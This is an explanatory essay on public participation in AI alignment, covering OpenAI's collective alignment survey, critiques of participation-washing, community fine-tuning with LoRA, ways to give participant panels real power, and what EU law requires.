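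Anthropic adopted only one principle from the constitution the public voted on in its later models, according to *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, by Oriane Peter and Kate Devlin. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, released in 2024, describes this principle as encouraging respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI asked the public about its Model Spec, a document it already used to set out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which had informed some changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) gave a fuller account.

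For that study, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four answers to each. One answer came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover a realistic range of opinion. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked the answers, explained their choices, and scored and wrote rubrics.

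OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement rate is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears. It measures agreement with one model's reading of the document, and OpenAI points out that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The model might have agreed with participants nearly as often without the Spec. Running the same comparison without the document would show how much of the agreement the Spec accounts for.

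The company looked for possible changes where the disagreement was greatest. In one approach, a reasoning model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked the drafts against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated approach missed, but a researcher could not read responses from a million people.

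OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing some and rejecting others. Proposals to change the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one change that OpenAI accepted, which concerned political content written for a broad audience. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) covers two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. One would have allowed political content tailored to particular people. The other, which OpenAI deferred, would have allowed erotica for adults.

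Refusing the first of these is defensible. OpenAI cited the risk of mass manipulation, and a participant who judges a single tailored message has no reason to think about millions of them. But participants had no chance to hear that argument and reconsider. OpenAI acknowledges that it also did not check its final proposals with them.

| Decision | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|
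| Subject matter | Participants could propose principles, within the moderators' rules | OpenAI chose the prompts and the answers |
| What participants did | Proposed statements and voted | Ranked answers, gave reasons and wrote rubrics |
| What counted as enough support | The researchers set the cut-off | OpenAI's staff and models judged each proposal |
| Final wording | The researchers | OpenAI, after internal review |
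| Result | A research model, and one principle in later products | Changes to the document that guides OpenAI's models |

OpenAI's participants had less freedom than Anthropic's, but they may have had more effect on a product people use. In a later post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in "public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment". This commits the company to keep asking for public feedback but leaves the decisions with OpenAI.

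### The participatory ceiling

Critics doubt that better surveys would change this. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Mona Sloane and her co-authors warned of participation-washing and distinguished three things that people call participation: work, consultation and justice. If a company trains a model on a patient's conversations without her consent or any payment, she participates as a worker. If she attends one focus group, the company has consulted her. Participation as justice would require a lasting relationship that also benefits her, and a say in whether anyone builds the model.

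On that scale, both projects count as consultation. Some of the public's input led to changes, and both companies published the limits of what they had done, so it would be unfair to call either project pure participation-washing. The accusation would be fair if either company claimed that the public now decides how its models behave.

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) reviewed attempts to involve people in shaping foundation models, which are large models that other developers adapt for many uses. These attempts included preference training, public rule-writing and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. Nearly all of them gave participants little power. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected communities can shape a model meant for almost every purpose.

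One reason is that a company gains little commercially by sharing control, since it answers to shareholders and is seldom liable for what others do with its model. It also takes a risk, because a community board can criticise it in public. Suresh and colleagues also point to Anthropic's public constitution, from which the researchers dropped contested questions such as whether a model should put individual or collective good first. By leaving these out, the developer decided that only points of agreement would count.

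The other reason, which would apply even if a charity owned the model, is that people know most about their own circumstances, while a general model needs rules that cover everyone's. A schoolteacher can say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but she has no special knowledge of whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions" in every conversation.

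Suresh and colleagues therefore propose moving most participation to two layers above the foundation model. A "subfloor" would serve one field, such as healthcare, and hold shared datasets, fine-tuned models, audits and rules. Charities, unions or local governments could own it. A "surface" is a single application, such as one clinic's chatbot. In their healthcare example, patients' organisations collect speech in different dialects and use it to fine-tune a shared transcription model. Clinics don't have to repeat the subfloor's testing. Each clinic and its patients then decide whether they want the tool in the consulting room at all, and patients keep the right to refuse it.

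Their case studies are hypothetical, though they discussed them with experts in each field. They also admit that a subfloor for the whole English language would concentrate power again, that the work could fall on people who already have too little time, and that it may be unclear which layer is responsible if a chatbot harms someone.

The argument about incentives is convincing but depends on circumstances that law or competition could change. The argument about universality is incomplete, because a general model can follow specific rules. A patients' panel could write the rule about stopping blood pressure tablets for ChatGPT as well as for a hospital. A panel with full control of a model that 2,000 patients use may also affect fewer lives than a panel that gets one sentence accepted into a document governing a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. However, the second panel would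 have no assurance that its sentence would stay in the document.

### Can communities align their own models?

Peter and Devlin accept much of this criticism. They argue that whoever aligns a model decides which views it repeats and which it suppresses, so a company keeps that power even if it includes more people in its process. They conclude that communities should be able to align models themselves.

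One technique that makes this affordable is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary SFT changes all of a model's parameters. LoRA leaves them as they are and trains a small addition:

$$W' = W + BA$$

*W* is one of the model's large tables of parameters, and *B* and *A* are much smaller tables whose product has the same shape as *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* might have 8 columns and *A* 8 rows. The community then trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. It can train them on ordinary demonstrations and keep the result as a separate file that anyone with the original model can add or remove.

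Peter and Devlin show what this could mean with two invented cases. In the first, communities train LoRA files that determine how video game characters who represent them speak. They license the files to game studios and can withdraw the licence if they find a storyline insulting. No community needs another's consent, and a group that disagrees can split off and train its own version.

For their second case, a chatbot that advises voters, they recommend nearly the opposite. If every political party trained its own adviser, voters might hear only what they already believed. A public institution should therefore run a single system, involve parties, citizens and independent monitors in its design, and keep the authority to settle disputes. Decentralising here means moving control from a foreign company to a country's own democratic institutions.

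The hospital's chatbot has something in common with both, because patients with kidney disease have a good claim to decide how a model talks about their illness but shouldn't have a separate version of the facts about doses. Peter and Devlin also recognise that some communities lack the money or skill to train a model, and that some may hold values that harm others. They have not tested either proposal.

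*Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, a related proposal from the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, puts more emphasis on what happens after release. It applies Joan Tronto's ethics of care to AI through six principles, including attentiveness, responsibility and responsiveness. A system should notice the needs of the people it affects and change when they say it has failed them. The institute presents the proposal as an addition to existing safety work and does not report having trained a model.

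In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and one of the people behind Civic AI, calls for "community-scale assistants" tuned to local history, dialects and norms. Training would reward answers that people with opposing views all find reasonable. Tang's main evidence is Taiwan's response to scam advertisements made with AI. The government sent 200,000 random text messages, and a representative group of 447 people discussed the problem in groups of ten. Parliament then unanimously passed new laws, and Tang writes that the advertisements were gone by 2025.

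This is a good example of citizens influencing a decision, because parliament could turn their proposals into law. It is only indirect evidence about aligning models, since the citizens were discussing how to regulate advertising. Tang was the digital minister at the time, and so is not a neutral judge of the results. The article also does not separate the effect of the deliberation from the effect of the laws, which experts might also have drafted.

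NADA is a better test of what local control achieves because its researchers trained a model. They started with a Google model, so control over how it discusses Islam passed from an American company to scholars in Qatar and Turkey. The change in its answers supports Peter and Devlin's claim that a local institution can redirect a model it did not build.

But much of the control stayed with Google, which had chosen most of what the model learned in pre-training. Ordinary Muslims had little say, and the researchers describe no way for someone who disagreed with the scholars to challenge an answer. A model can therefore be local without being participatory, and someone who asks it whether to fast may find a decision by a committee in Doha no easier to change than one by a company in California.

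### What would give participants real influence?

Any developer can make participation harder to ignore by giving up specific powers in advance. The least demanding step is to publish reasons for rejecting input, as OpenAI did in general terms for the proposals it turned down. Published reasons don't force a developer to change its decisions, but they give a panel something to question. For example, a panel repeatedly told that its proposals are too expensive can ask to see the budget.

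A veto binds the developer, but neither Anthropic's participants nor OpenAI's had one. It works best on a narrow matter, such as the rule on stopping medicines, where the panel knows what it is blocking. However, a panel could delay an urgent correction. To limit this risk, the hospital could keep the right to withdraw any answer that pharmacists consider dangerous, provided the panel votes on the replacement within two weeks. The hospital would also have to remain liable for the model's advice, or it could use the veto to shift responsibility onto the panel.

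Participants need a way to check that the developer has kept its promises. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code they used to select principles, so anyone can repeat that step, but outsiders can't repeat the training. An independent auditor with access to the hospital's files could compare the demonstrations the panel approved with those in the training set, and test whether the released model is the one the panel saw. The panel should help choose the auditor, since an auditor who depends on the hospital for future work may be reluctant to report a problem.

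Participants also need a right to reopen decisions, because even a fair decision can turn out badly once a model is in use. Mukamakuza and Kato's proposal is useful, whatever the value of their simulations, because it would let community panels reject datasets and trigger retraining. The hospital could adopt a rule that it must hold a review and publish the result if a quarter of the panel, or any patient harmed by an answer, asks for one. Requiring a quarter of the panel would prevent one determined member from reopening the same question every month.

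People who own their data can also threaten to withdraw it. Peter and Devlin cite the Māori community in New Zealand, which licenses data about itself and decides who may use it and on what terms. The threat is stronger when the developer needs the data more. A hospital whose model relies on 2,800 patients' answers has to take it seriously, while a large company could quickly replace those answers with synthetic ones. Suresh and colleagues suggest that data owners pool their claims, as journalists could through a union, because a developer can ignore one contributor more easily than a whole profession.

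Each of these powers slows a project down, and a developer may respond by not inviting anyone. They also make the choice of panel members more important. If 12 volunteers can block a rule that affects 100,000 patients, the other patients have reason to ask who chose the volunteers.

### What does the law require?

As of October 2026, European law encourages participation in AI development much more than it requires it. The most direct provision, Article 95 of the European Union's AI Act, requires the EU's AI Office and the member states to facilitate voluntary codes of conduct. These may cover inclusive and diverse design, including diverse development teams and "the promotion of stakeholders' participation in that process". Civil society organisations may help to draw up a code, but a code could satisfy the article with a single consultation.

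The Act's binding rules on data concern quality and documentation. For high-risk systems, a category that can include AI in medical devices, Article 10 covers how developers collect and label training data. It requires them to use relevant and sufficiently representative datasets and to look for biases that could harm people. A hospital could meet these duties with data written by its own staff. For general-purpose models, Article 53 requires a public summary of the training content, which can help outsiders criticise a dataset after the developer has used it.

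Other provisions come closer to consultation but apply at deployment. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private ones must assess the effect of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. The Act's preamble suggests that they could involve representatives of affected groups but does not require it. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

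The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a slightly stronger rule. When an organisation has to assess the risks of processing personal data, Article 35 requires it to seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate". If the hospital planned to train on real patients' messages, it might have to consult those patients. It would not have to follow their advice, and the rule does not require it to consult future users whose data it never collected.

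None of these provisions requires a developer to let the public write, choose or approve training data. A patients' panel that wants an enforceable veto has to secure it in a contract with the hospital before its members hand over their answers.
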